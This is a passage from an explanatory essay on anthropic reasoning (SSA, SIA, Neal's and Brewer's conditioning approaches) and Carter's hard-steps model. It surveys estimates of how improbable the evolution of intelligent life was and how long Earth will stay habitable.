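Critics of SSA also point to the Doomsday argument, in which SSA implies that humanity will end relatively soon. You are roughly the 70 billionth human. That position is 1,000 times more likely if there will be 200 billion humans in total than if there will be 200 trillion, so SSA multiplies the odds of the shorter future by 1,000. SIA cancels this shift because it favors the longer future by the same factor for containing 1,000 times more people. Neal considers the argument absurd, chiefly because its answer changes with the reference class.

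Bostrom compares choosing a reference class to choosing a prior probability, which reasonable people may do differently. Neal objects that a prior expresses a belief about the world, while a choice of reference class does not. Bostrom and Ćirković prefer a more flexible theory that treats each moment of a person's life as a separate observer and allows the reference class to change with what the person knows. This lets them reject both the Doomsday argument and SIA. It also leaves forecasters more choices, and two forecasters with the same evidence can still disagree.

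Another decision is whether to count people or civilizations. Shulman uses a version of SSA in which you treat your planet as a random sample from the planets with civilizations. That suits a question about how often planets produce civilizations, but it gives a planet of a million people the same weight as a planet of a trillion. Counting people gives the same result if a civilization's population size is unrelated to how hard it was to evolve.

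### Neal's Full Non-Indexical Conditioning

Neal proposes to do without both assumptions. In his approach, Full Non-Indexical Conditioning, you update on everything you remember, including seemingly irrelevant details such as the name of your kindergarten teacher. To do this, you ask how likely it is under each hypothesis that someone, somewhere, has exactly those memories. "Non-indexical" means that you leave out the fact that this person is you.

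Suppose you are a subject in an experiment that has between 1 and 20 subjects, with each number equally likely. You toss a coin three times and get heads, tails, tails. If you update only on the fact that some subject got this sequence, having 20 subjects becomes about 7 times as likely as having one. If you update on all your memories, it becomes 20 times as likely, because each additional place is another chance for someone exactly like you to take part. The sequence you tossed then doesn't affect the answer, as common sense suggests.

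The same reasoning applies to civilizations. If there are *C* of them, and each has a tiny probability ε of producing someone with your memories, the probability that such a person exists is about *C*ε. The easy scenario has about 10^1000 times as many civilizations, so the existence of such a person favors it by the same factor as under SIA. Neal avoids choosing a reference class, because people who could not have had your memories don't affect this probability.

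Your memories also make the evidence more local than SIA might suggest. You remember a particular night sky, so in a universe of moderate size, someone with your memories could only have evolved on a planet around our sun. The update from your existence then depends on how likely intelligence was to evolve here. That likelihood tells you about other planets only if you have a general theory of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve.

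Neal extends the approach to cover the absence of visible aliens. Let *p* be the probability that someone with your memories arises if no other species interferes, and assume that intelligence elsewhere becomes more common in proportion to *p*. Let *f* reflect how often civilizations spread or make contact, and *V* the opportunities they have had to reach us. The expected number of species that would have interfered is *fpV*, and the probability that you exist without having seen any is:

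*p* × exp(−*fpV*)

For fixed *f* and *V*, this is highest when the expected number, *fpV*, equals 1. It is about 37 times lower when the expected number is 0.01, because you were less likely to evolve, and about 800 times lower when it is 10, because someone would probably have interfered. Neal's approach therefore favours common intelligence only up to a point, and models of expanding civilizations can help set that point when correcting the computation estimate.

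This ceiling also reduces overconfidence about any single evolutionary step. In one of Neal's examples, a forecaster's average estimate for the probability of a step such as the origin of multicellular life is 0.111. Updating on the forecaster's own existence raises it to 0.137 if civilizations can't interfere with one another, but only to 0.116 with a moderate chance of interference. The rest of the evidence that intelligence is common raises the estimates for other steps whose probabilities are also uncertain.

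The approach fails if the universe is large enough to contain exact duplicates of you. Neal supposes that each of a person's 10^11 neurons stores one bit, which allows about 10^30,000,000,000 possible sets of memories. The 10^1000 living planets of the hard scenario are far too few to make duplicates likely. In an infinite universe, however, someone with your memories almost certainly exists in either scenario, so the update disappears. The ability to learn from experiments disappears too, because for every possible result, someone remembers seeing it. Neal recommends ignoring infinity for now. This is practical, but it leaves the infinite case unresolved, and many cosmologists think the universe is infinite.

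### Full Indexical Conditioning

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, keep Neal's rule of using all one's memories but restore the step he left out. In their approach, Full Indexical Conditioning, the evidence is that a person with your memories exists and that this person is the one selected from all the observers. Its probability is the product of two terms:

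P(you exist) × P(you are selected, given that you exist)

They compare this to running a simulation of a universe. If no observers appear, the program reports that there were none. If some appear, it picks one at random and returns that observer's memories, which are your data.

With *M* observers in the universe, the existence term is ε*M* and the sampling term is 1/*M*. The two values of *M* cancel, so a large population gains no advantage over a small one. All that remains is the requirement that *M* be at least 1. If there are *N* suitable planets, and each has a probability *q* of producing observers, the likelihood is proportional to:

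1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

With a million planets, the probability that at least one has observers is almost 1 if *q*, the chance for each planet, is one in a thousand, 0.63 if *q* is one in a million and 0.001 if *q* is one in a billion. Our existence is therefore evidence only against hypotheses on which there would probably be no observers anywhere. It favours the easy scenario over the hard one by only about 1.6 to 1 if there are 10^1000 living planets, but it practically rules out the hard scenario if there are 10^22.

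Brewer and colleagues prefer this result to Neal's. Suppose a forecaster starts out treating each order of magnitude as equally likely for the chance that life arises on a suitable planet. Under Neal's approach, the forecaster's existence alone would make them 99.9% confident that the chance is greater than one in a thousand. Brewer and colleagues regard this as another case of the presumptuous philosopher.

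Brewer and colleagues also argue that the reference class problem is only apparent. Suppose a woman born in Wales wants to use that fact to estimate the share of people who are Welsh. She can treat herself as drawn from the United Kingdom or from the whole world. The Welsh share of the world equals the Welsh share of the UK multiplied by the UK's share of the world, so the larger class only adds another proportion to estimate. They conclude that the choice doesn't affect substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question. For example, a class containing only yourself is too small and turns their method into Neal's.

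That condition is a problem for the evolutionary question. A forecaster wants to know what share of living planets produce intelligence, so the reference class should arguably include living things on planets that don't produce it. If the class includes all animals, the existence term still grows with the number of intelligent observers, but the sampling term now falls with the number of animals. The likelihood becomes roughly proportional to the share of living planets that produce intelligence, and the easy scenario regains its factor of about 10^1000. Brewer and colleagues expect a change of class to make little difference to their result about the abundance of life, but this change reverses the conclusion about intelligence. One could exclude animals because they can't reason about evidence, but that is also a judgement about the reference class.

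They also apply the method to the early appearance of life on Earth, which many people take as evidence that life starts easily. Suppose life begins at an average rate of λ times per billion years on each of *N* habitable planets, began here after *t* = 0.5 billion years, and could have begun at any time in a window of *T* = 10 billion years. In a simplified model where every living planet has the same number of observers, the likelihood is proportional to:

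(1 − exp(−*N*λ*T*)) × λ exp(−λ*t*) / (1 − exp(−λ*T*))

The first bracketed term is the probability that life begins anywhere. The rest is the probability density for life beginning when it did on Earth, given that it began within the window. With many planets, the likelihood peaks at about 0.74 when λ is 2 per billion years. For much lower rates it levels off at 0.1, and it falls further only when the rate is so low that life would probably not begin anywhere. The early start therefore favours a fast rate over an extremely slow one by a factor of only about 7. Brewer and colleagues conclude that life could still be very rare, and attribute an earlier, more confident result to a prior that already favoured high rates.

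### Choosing a theory for a forecast

Philosophers have not settled which theory is right, so a forecaster can divide confidence among them. Suppose the easy and hard scenarios start at even odds. SIA then gives the hard scenario a probability of nearly 0%, while SSA with a reference class of intelligent observers leaves it at 50%. A forecaster who gives each theory half their confidence should average these to about 25%. With only 10% confidence in SIA and the rest in SSA, the result is about 45%. In both cases, almost all of the remaining probability of the hard scenario comes from SSA, so further evidence has to address how likely that scenario is if SSA is right.

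A forecaster should also avoid counting our existence twice. If SIA has already raised the probability of easy evolution because we exist, our existence can't raise it again as separate evidence. The number of observers and the reference class should stay the same throughout the calculation.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects weaken the evolutionary argument without defeating it. SIA strongly supports the premise that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. SSA may give it moderate support, but only after a forecaster considers the timing of evolutionary steps and the independent evolution of similar abilities.

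| Theory | Verdict on the premise that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, class of intelligent observers | Existence leaves the starting odds unchanged | Timing of evolutionary steps; abilities that evolved more than once |
| SSA, class of all animals | Very strong support | A reason to include animals in the class |
| SIA | Very strong support, though intelligence may still be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system | Why we see no aliens; whether we are simulated; a way to compare infinite populations |
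| Full Non-Indexical Conditioning | Much the same as SIA in a finite universe; no support if exact duplicates of you are certain to exist | Size of the universe; how often civilizations would interfere with one another |
| Full Indexical Conditioning, class of conscious observers | Existence rules out only difficulties that would probably leave the universe without observers | Number of habitable planets; timing of evolutionary steps; a reason to exclude other animals |

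## Counting improbable steps with Carter's model

Under SSA with a reference class of intelligent observers, a forecaster cannot use the existence of humans alone to estimate how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. The date humans appeared is more useful, since observers could appear early or late in the life of their planet. In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter used this date to estimate how many improbable steps evolution had to complete to produce humans.

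### Two timescales that need not match

Carter began with a coincidence, which Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) describe in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Humans appeared when the Earth was about 5 billion years old, and the Sun will burn hydrogen steadily for about 10 billion years in total. These times differ by only a factor of two, even though mutation and selection set the pace of evolution and nuclear reactions determine how long the Sun lasts. Because these causes are unrelated, one time could easily have been thousands or trillions of times longer than the other.

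Carter asked how long evolution would take, on average, to produce intelligent observers if it had unlimited time. If the average were much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, we should find ourselves on a young planet.

If the average were about equal to the Sun's lifetime, the date of our arrival would be unsurprising, but two unrelated processes would have to run on the same timescale by chance. Carter thought this implausible, which left an average much longer than the Sun's lifetime. Most planets would then never produce observers. On the few that did, observers would have to arrive before their star made the planet uninhabitable, often after much of the available time had passed.

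The date at which we evolved does little to separate the last two possibilities. Suppose a planet can support complex life for 5.5 billion years and intelligence needs one random event. Under SSA, arrival at 4.4 billion years is only about 1.4 times as likely if the average wait is vastly longer than 5.5 billion years than if it equals 5.5 billion years. Carter's conclusion therefore depends on how unlikely it was, before considering the date, that the average wait would be close to the available time. A forecaster who spreads probability evenly over 20 orders of magnitude for the average wait would give about a 5% chance that it is within a factor of three of the available time.

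SIA reverses the conclusion because it favours an average wait close to the time that intelligence took to appear on Earth, so Carter's argument is mainly for people who accept SSA or a theory that treats the evidence similarly. The argument also assumes that nothing on Earth held evolution back, but Mills and colleagues propose that a slow rise in oxygen did.

### Why the chance grows as *t*^*n*

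A hard step is a necessary evolutionary transition whose expected waiting time exceeds the planet's habitable window, the period when the planet can support the life in question. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, illustrates the idea with a die. Rolling two sixes in a row takes 42 throws on average, so it is easy with hundreds of throws but hard with only 12, when the chance of success is about 24%.

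Suppose a step has a constant chance λ of happening per billion years. The probability that it has happened by time *t* is 1 − exp(−λ*t*), which is almost exactly λ*t* when λ*t* is small. Among planets where the step happens within a habitable window of length *T*, a fraction *t*/*T* therefore complete it by time *t*, and the average date is halfway through the window, however small λ is.

Now suppose evolution must complete two hard steps in order. Draw a graph with the date of the first step on one axis and the date of the second on the other. Every point has about the same probability density, λ₁λ₂. The points where both steps are complete by time *t*, in the right order, form a triangle with an area of *t*²/2, so the probability of finishing by then is λ₁λ₂*t*²/2. With three steps, the triangle becomes a pyramid with a volume of *t*³/6. With *n* steps, the probability is:

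λ₁λ₂…λₙ × *t*^*n*/*n*!

Here *n*! means *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1. To find when successful planets finish, divide this probability by its value for the whole window. All the λs cancel, along with *n*!, and the fraction of successful planets that have finished by time *t* is:

(*t*/*T*)^*n*

On successful planets, the dates of *n* hard steps behave like *n* points placed at random on a line of length *T*. Placing *n* + 1 random points on a circle of circumference *T* and cutting the circle at one of them gives the same arrangement. By symmetry, every gap between neighboring points on the circle has the same average length, *T*/(*n* + 1). On the line, these gaps are the times before each step and the time left after the last one. Step number *r* therefore happens on average at *rT*/(*n* + 1), and the expected time left over is *T*/(*n* + 1).

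Suppose a planet has a window of 5.5 billion years to complete four hard steps. If each step takes 55 billion years on average, about one planet in 250,000 completes all four in time. If each takes 5.5 trillion years on average, about one in 24 trillion does. In both cases, the average gap between steps on successful planets is about 1.1 billion years.

### Hanson's locks

In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) gives a more concrete example, in which you have one hour to open five locks in order by trial and error. The first lock has one dial, the second has two, and so on up to five. Each dial has ten numbers, so each lock takes ten times as long on average as the one before. You would open all five within the hour about once in 10,000 attempts. The table gives the average times for those successful attempts.

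| Lock | Average time with no deadline | Average time when you open all five within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| One dial | 36 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Two dials | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Three dials | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| Four dials | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| Five dials | 100 hours | 14 minutes |
| Time left at the end | | 14 minutes |

Someone who saw only the successful attempts could tell that the first two locks were easy, but not that the fifth was ten times as hard as the fourth, because an attempt in which the fourth or fifth lock took its usual time would have failed.

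These times are averages, and individual attempts vary widely. Hanson calculates that the standard deviation of each time is at least 76% of its mean. The gaps between evolutionary steps also vary widely, so a short gap is poor evidence that a step was easy. With four hard steps in 5.5 billion years, any particular gap has about a 20% chance of being shorter than 300 million years and a 16% chance of being longer than 2 billion.

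### Estimating the number of steps

If our arrival date is typical, the time elapsed is *nT*/(*n* + 1) and the time left is *T*/(*n* + 1). Dividing one by the other gives a simple estimate:

*n* = time elapsed / time left

The Earth had liquid water by about 4.4 billion years ago. If complex life can survive for another 1.1 billion years, the estimate is 4.4/1.1, or four hard steps.

Other numbers of steps are also consistent with our date. We arrived 80% of the way through the window, so with *n* steps the chance of arriving at least this early is 0.8^*n*. For seven steps this is 21%, which is too high to rule seven out. The last column of the table gives the likelihood of arriving at exactly this point for each number of steps, with four steps set to 1.

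| Hard steps | Average time left (billion years) | Chance of arriving this early or earlier | Likelihood relative to four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 80% | 0.49 |
| 2 | 1.83 | 64% | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 41% | 1 |
| 7 | 0.69 | 21% | 0.90 |
| 12 | 0.42 | 7% | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 1% | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 2 × 10^-10 | 10^-8 |

The evidence favours four steps over either one or twelve by only about two to one. A single arrival date cannot give a precise count. Forecasters should treat four as the middle of a wide range and avoid arguments that fail if the true number is two or eight.

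### Why published counts differ

Carter originally proposed one or two hard steps because he expected the Earth to remain habitable for about another 5 billion years. With roughly as much habitable time ahead of us as behind us, the formula gives one hard step. He suggested the origin of the genetic code and a final breakthrough in brain development as candidates.

Climate researchers later concluded that the brightening Sun would end complex life much sooner. In *Implications of an Anthropic Model of Evolution for Emergence of Complex Life*, Watson (2008) assumed about a billion years were left. His best guess was four steps, and he put the number below ten. Carter, assuming about the same time left, revised his own estimate to between four and eight. According to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, Waltham found in 2017 that models with up to 12 steps fall within a 95% confidence interval. Waltham's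 12 is an upper limit, so it is compatible with Watson's best guess of four.

Researchers also use the fossil record to choose among the possible numbers of steps. Carter identified four major transitions between the origin of life and humans: photosynthesising bacteria, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction and large animals. The gaps between them range from about 0.6 to 1.3 billion years. Adding the origin of life and the arrival of humans makes six steps. Carter preferred six if life began on Mars, which he considered very plausible, and five if all of our evolution took place on Earth.

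Hanson used the fossil record differently and estimated seven to nine steps. He thought a typical gap of about 300 million years fitted the record best, partly because the last common ancestor of mammals and birds lived about that long ago and brains later grew in both groups. He pointed out that this estimate can be tested, because it implies that the Earth's habitable window should close in about 300 million years. Most climate models now put the end much later. If the average time remaining were 300 million years, the chance of having 1.35 billion years or more left would be only about 1%.

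Lists of important transitions can include many more steps than the timing supports. An article in Nautilus describes seven difficult transitions that Watson identified, including the joining of separate replicating molecules into chromosomes. Some of the seven may have been easy. Mills and colleagues compare eight published lists, which originally contained between two and ten candidates. Some authors count sexual reproduction separately, while others treat it as part of the origin of complex cells, so they disagree partly about where one step ends and another begins.

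The five candidates that appear most often on these lists are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. Mills and colleagues find that the gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion. Random steps should be spaced less evenly, with a standard deviation of around 0.7 billion years, although supporters of the model cite the even spacing as evidence for it. There are too few gaps to draw a firm conclusion from the difference, but the regularity may partly reflect which milestones people choose to list.

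### How long the Earth will remain habitable

The estimate depends heavily on when complex life will end. As the Sun brightens and the Earth warms, rain dissolves silicate rocks faster, which removes more carbon dioxide from the air. This weathering limits the warming, but could eventually leave plants with too little carbon dioxide for photosynthesis, and land animals without food. In 1982, Lovelock and Whitfield estimated that this would happen in only 100 million years. Ten years later, Caldeira and Kasting extended the estimate to 900 million, because some plants, such as maize, can grow with much less carbon dioxide.

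Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, argue that plants have considerably longer left. Recent data suggest that weathering speeds up less with temperature than earlier models assumed. Plants also speed up weathering by making soil more acidic, so as they decline, the loss of carbon dioxide slows and can temporarily reverse. In this model, plants die of heat rather than carbon dioxide starvation, after about 1.6 to 1.86 billion years, when the average surface temperature reaches 65°C, the highest that any land plant is known to tolerate repeatedly. If temperature affects weathering more strongly, plants would still starve, in some cases after only 550 million years.

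With 1.8 billion years left, the estimated number of hard steps falls to 4.4/1.8, or about 2.4. The chance of arriving this early with seven steps falls from 21% to 9%, and with twelve steps it is less than 2%.

*Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) supports a longer window using a three-dimensional climate model. Haqq-Misra and Wolf ran 29 simulations with different amounts of sunlight and carbon dioxide, and found that simpler models had overestimated how much a brighter Sun would warm the Earth. At one extreme, where weathering removes enough carbon dioxide to keep the temperature constant, plants last between 1.35 and 1.84 billion years, depending on how little carbon dioxide they can survive on. At the other, where carbon dioxide stays constant and the planet warms, they last between 1.68 and 1.87 billion years.

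The oceans could disappear before then. In a runaway greenhouse, water vapor traps heat, which causes more evaporation until no water is left on the surface. Haqq-Misra and Wolf report that climate models predict this in 1.1 to 2.19 billion years. The earlier date restores the estimate of four steps, and the later one gives two.

| Source | Time left (billion years) | Hard steps |
|---|---|---|
| Carter, 1983 | About 5 | 1–2 |
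| Hanson | 0.3, as a prediction | 7–9 |
| Watson | About 1 | 4, fewer than 10 |
| Carter, 2007 | About 1 | 4–8, best fit 5 or 6 |
| Waltham, 2017 | About 1 | Up to 12 |
| Graham and colleagues | Up to 1.86 | 2–3 |
| Haqq-Misra and Wolf, using the same formula | 1.35–1.87 | 2.4–3.3 |

The start of the window matters less. Heavy asteroid impacts may have prevented lasting life until 3.9 billion years ago. Starting the window then lowers the estimate from 4 to 3.5 if 1.1 billion years remain, or from 2.4 to 2.2 if 1.8 billion remain.

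A longer future also affects whether the origin of life looks like a hard step. In *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998), Hanson points out that life can appear early on a successful planet even if it rarely starts. With four hard steps in 5.5 billion years, the first has a 32% chance of happening within 500 million years and a 7% chance of happening within 100 million. With two steps in 6.2 billion years, the chances fall to about 16% and 3%. Graham and colleagues note that life may have appeared anywhere from almost immediately to 800 million years after the Earth became habitable. The earliest dates would be weak evidence that life starts easily, while the latest would be entirely consistent with a hard step.

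### What the model assumes

The derivation assumes that the steps happen in a fixed order, that each has a constant chance of happening once the previous one is complete, and that evolution never loses a completed step.

The assumption that the steps happen in a fixed order matters least. If they could happen in any order, the fraction of successful planets that finish by time *t* would still be (*t*/*T*)^*n*. The order matters only when a researcher tries to match a particular step, such as the origin of complex cells, to a date.

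The assumption that each step has a constant chance per year is more serious. Suppose there is only one hard step, but its chance per year grows with the cube of time as the environment improves. The probability of completing it by time *t* then grows as *t*^4, just as it would with four steps and constant chances. An observer who knew only the arrival date could not distinguish these histories. Carter argues that allowing for changing rates is hardly worthwhile because the dates already vary so much by chance. This is reasonable for modest changes, but some changes on Earth were enormous. Mills and colleagues estimate that the air has reliably contained enough oxygen for humans for only about the last 400 million years.

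Carter considers the possibility that outside conditions kept oxygen too low for large animals to evolve until less than a billion years ago. The relevant window would then be much shorter, and the estimate would return to one or two steps. He prefers to treat oxygen as a product of evolution, since photosynthesising bacteria released it and later organisms helped it build up. On that view, the wait for oxygen is part of the time evolution needed to complete its steps, so the longer window is the right one.

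A useful trait counts as a separate step only if it spreads widely and survives, so that the next one can appear even a billion years later. Suppose instead that intelligence required ten rare mutations to occur in the same small population before any of them died out. The chance of this might be tiny, but it would be roughly the same in every period, so all ten together would be one hard step in the model. Hanson's example is an animal that needs a large brain and good hands at the same time.

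### What the count rules out

If the assumptions are roughly right, evolution did not need hundreds of lucky steps spread through the history of life. With 100 hard steps in a window of 5.5 billion years, successful planets would have an average of 54 million years left. The chance of having at least 1.1 billion years left would be about 2 in 10 billion, and it would be even smaller if the remaining time were longer.

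Evolution may still have needed thousands of easy steps, since these would take little of the available time. The model also gives no information about steps that a planet has only one chance to pass, such as forming in the right kind of solar system. Hanson calls these discrete steps. A planet passes such a step at the start or not at all, so the step's improbability does not affect the timing of what follows.

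The model also limits how many separate hard steps recent evolution is likely to have included. Hanson concludes that our ancestors probably passed through at most one hard step in the last 100 million years. If there were four in total and the last one happened close to the present, the chance that any of the other three also happened within the last 100 million years is about 7%.

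## Estimating how improbable the transitions were

Carter's model estimates how many hard steps there were but not how hard each one was, because difficulty barely affects when the steps happen on planets where they all succeed. In 2021, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead started with a fixed list of transitions and estimated how long each one takes on average. They concluded that the average waits probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. Other researchers have since proposed explanations for the same dates that require much less luck.

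### The 2021 model

The model covers up to four transitions: the origin of life, the origin of eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have nuclei), sexual reproduction and intelligence. Human evolution required all four, and scientists disagree widely about how likely each one was. In the main version, Earth becomes habitable 4.2 billion years ago, life begins 3.8 billion years ago, eukaryotes appear 1.8 billion years ago, sexual reproduction 1.2 billion years ago, and intelligence now. Earth stays habitable for complex life for another billion years, so the habitable window is 5.2 billion years long.

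Each transition can happen only after the previous one, and then has a constant chance per year. If its average wait is β, the probability density for a wait of length *t* is (1/β) exp(−*t*/β). With three transitions, the likelihood of the dates we observe is:

[(1/β₁) exp(−*t*₁/β₁) × (1/β₂) exp(−*t*₂/β₂) × (1/β₃) exp(−*t*₃/β₃)] / *F*

Here *F* is the probability that a planet completes all three transitions within its habitable window. Dividing by *F* corrects for the selection effect, since observers can arise only on planets that complete all three transitions in time.

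This division stops the likelihood from falling to zero as the waits grow. When every wait is far longer than the window of length *L*, the exponentials are all close to 1 and the numerator is about 1/(β₁β₂β₃). The probability of success is about *L*³/(6β₁β₂β₃), as in Carter's model. Dividing the numerator by this probability cancels the βs and leaves 6/*L*³, or *n*!/*L*^*n* for *n* transitions, however long the waits are.

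Suppose that life, eukaryotes and intelligence all have the same average wait. The last two columns give the relative likelihood of the dates with and without dividing by *F*.

| Average wait for each transition (billion years) | Chance of completing all three in time | Likelihood with the correction (1 = its limit) | Likelihood without the correction (1 = its peak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Almost 100% | 10^-14 | 3 × 10^-14 |
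| 1 | 89% | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| 1.4 | 72% | 0.59 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.6% | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10^-8 | 1.00 | 5 × 10^-8 |
| 10^10 | 2 × 10^-29 | 1.00 | 5 × 10^-29 |

The dates are strong evidence against very short waits, because evolution would have finished long ago if waits were that short. They are almost no help in distinguishing a wait of 10 billion years from one of 10^10 billion, although the chance of success differs by about 27 orders of magnitude between the two.

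### What the prior contributes

Before considering the dates, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assigned probabilities to different waits using a log-uniform prior, which treats every order of magnitude as equally likely. It runs from 10^-14 billion years, about five minutes, to 10^10 billion years. A prior that treated every number of years in that range as equally likely would put 90% of its weight on waits longer than 10^9 billion years, while one that treated every rate as equally likely would put nearly all its weight on extremely short waits. The log-uniform prior avoids concentrating its weight at either extreme, but it still requires a choice of endpoints.

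With the origin of life, eukaryotes and intelligence in the model, taking the dates into account lowers the probability that the transition rates give more than a 1% chance of success within Earth's lifetime from 27% (the prior) to 0.22% (the posterior). There is about a 70% posterior probability that the chance of success is below 1 in 10^24, which is so low that we might be the only intelligent species in the observable universe.

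The number of transitions also matters. With only life and intelligence included, 2.6% of the posterior weight lies on rates that give more than a 1% chance of success, compared with 0.03% when all four transitions are included. Some of this drop comes from the prior, because each added transition is another step that can fail.

Counting orders of magnitude roughly explains the 0.22%. If the dates rule out average waits much shorter than a billion years, ten orders of magnitude remain below the prior's upper bound for each transition, and only about one of them gives the transition a reasonable chance of finishing in time. All three transitions are that quick in about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of the remaining combinations. Lowering the upper bound would remove many of the slow combinations and raise this share.

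Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated how low the bound would have to be to change their conclusion. The table gives the longest average wait the prior could allow for each transition, in billions of years.

| Transitions in the model | For 10% of the weight to give more than a 1% chance of success | For 50% of the weight to give more than a 1% chance | For 50% of the weight to give more than a 10% chance |
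|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63,000 | 63 | 16 |
| 3 | 250 | 16 | 6 |
| 4 | 63 | 10 | 4 |

They consider bounds this low unreasonable because some transitions may have needed a rare combination of features. If a transition requires one exact combination of *N* features that can each take two forms, its rate falls in proportion to 2^−*N*, so 33 such features slow it by a factor of almost 10^10. They also compare the origin of life to a random search through every possible shape of a protein with 300 building blocks. There are more than 10^285 shapes, so the search would never finish. Real proteins usually fold within seconds because evolution has favoured sequences that fold reliably, but natural selection could not have helped in this way before life began.

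This argument for very long waits is strongest for the origin of life. Later transitions could build on natural selection, although a useful intermediate stage may not always have existed. For example, the first eukaryote seems to have taken in a bacterium without having the machinery that modern cells use to swallow other cells. It may also have had to evolve new defences against stray bacterial DNA before its tiny population died out. For language, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest that a rare combination of individually useless mutations might have been necessary. That suggestion depends on language having originated suddenly, and the genetic evidence for this is weak.

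A forecaster who doesn't accept the log-uniform prior can use the likelihoods directly. Suppose they start at even odds between an average wait per transition of 1.4 billion years and one of 10^10 billion years. The dates favour the longer wait by only 1.7 to 1, so its probability rises from 50% to 63%. Almost all of the very high confidence in extreme luck comes from the wide range of long waits that the log-uniform prior allows.

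Uncertain dates weaken the result further. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues ran a version with only two transitions, in which life took between 0 and 900 million years to appear and eukaryotes took another 0.8 to 2.8 billion. The posterior probability that the chance of success exceeded 1% was 16%, compared with 4.1% when they used single dates. For the origin of life alone, *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) cites a 2012 analysis by Spiegel and Turner in which the result also depended mostly on the prior.

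SIA reverses the conclusion. It weights each set of rates by the number of observers that set would produce, which multiplies the likelihood by *F*. This cancels the division by *F* and leaves the last column of the likelihood table. SIA therefore favours an average wait of 1.4 billion years over one of 10^10 billion years by about 2 × 10^28 to 1. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that SIA would undermine their result, but they object to SIA on much the same grounds as in the story of the presumptuous philosopher.

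### Whether the result applies to other planets

In a review of the work for the journal Inference, Charles Lineweaver of the Australian National University compares the method to timing a crow as it solves puzzles of unknown difficulty. The crow is 40 minutes into a 50-minute test and solved the last puzzle about a second ago. We can learn about crows elsewhere by timing this one only if other crows exist. Eukaryotes, sexual reproduction and human-like intelligence all arose in our lineage, while hundreds of other major lineages on Earth never produced them. Lineweaver therefore sees no reason to expect the same transitions on other planets.

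This objection would make intelligence more likely only if other planets had easier routes to it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that if much easier routes existed, most observers would have evolved by them, and we should expect to have done so too. Lineweaver doesn't suggest that such routes exist. He regards human-like intelligence as a peculiarity of one species, which would make it at least as rare as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude.

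Hanson replied in a letter to Inference (2022) that Earth's chance of producing advanced life is evidence about other planets' chances. Suppose this chance varies among planets and its logarithm follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. Planets with a higher chance succeed more often, so the median chance among successful planets is about 200 times the median among all planets. For 499 in 500 successful planets, the chance is within a factor of about 1,200 of the median for successful planets, so Earth's should be too. If Earth's chance was tiny, the chance on an ordinary planet is therefore probably tiny too, but the size of the gap depends on how much planets vary, which nobody knows.

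Hanson also argues from the absence of visible civilizations. He assumes that a civilization at our level has at least a one-in-a-million chance of becoming permanently visible across its galaxy within ten million years. Our galaxy has about 2 × 10^11 stars. If the expected number of visible civilizations there by now is below 1,000, then at most one star in 200 has produced a civilization at our level. Extending the argument to the nearest hundred thousand galaxies lowers the limit to one star in 200,000. Intelligence could still be fairly common under either limit, so the argument gives little support to estimates such as 1 in 10^24.

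The argument also depends on civilizations becoming visible over great distances. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, model a more limited search, in which Earth has listened for about 65 years and can detect signals only within a certain distance. In their model, life on each planet can advance until it sends signals, but it can also suffer setbacks. If life typically needs about 4.5 billion years to start sending signals, as on Earth, the median probability that we would have received one is below 6%. The lack of radio signals is therefore weak evidence that intelligence is rare. The model does not cover Hanson's case of a civilization that is permanently visible across its galaxy.

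### Environmental windows

Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps at all. In their model, evolution produced each major innovation reasonably soon after Earth's environment allowed it, and the environment changed slowly. They express the oxygen that each innovation needed as a share of the amount in today's air:

- **Eukaryotes** probably needed between 0.001% and 0.4%, which the air has contained since about 2.2 billion years ago, if not earlier.
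- **Animals** may have needed between 0.1% and 1%. Researchers disagree about whether oxygen reached this level shortly before animals appeared or hundreds of millions of years earlier.
- **Humans** need at least 53% to 59%, judging by the highest permanent settlements, which puts the opening of the human window about 400 million years ago.
- **Open fires**, on which industry depended, need about 88%, which the air probably reached at around the same time.

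Humans appeared early in the human window, between 18% and 27% of the way through if complex life has 1.1 to 1.8 billion years left. If one hard step was needed after oxygen rose, the chance of arriving this early is also 18% to 27%. If two were needed, the chance is 3% to 7%. This is moderate evidence against several hard steps in the last 400 million years, at least if nothing else sped them up.

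The oxygen explanation is less convincing for the earlier transitions. Eukaryotes appeared perhaps 400 million years after there was enough oxygen for them, and the delay for animals may have been similar or longer. Oxygen also cannot explain when the photosynthesis that released it first evolved. Mills and colleagues suggest that the seas may first have had to cool below about 70°C, but in many climate models they were already much cooler.

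Their model also works only if the environmental changes were likely. Some researchers think that once photosynthesis began to release oxygen, the gas was bound to build up in the air, though estimates of how long this would take range from about a hundred thousand years to hundreds of millions. If the rise of oxygen instead depended on luck, there are still hard steps, but they are geological. If it was almost inevitable, it is still an unexplained coincidence that it took a few billion years, a time similar to the Sun's lifetime.

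Mills and colleagues also question whether an innovation that seems to have happened only once must have been improbable. They give three other explanations:

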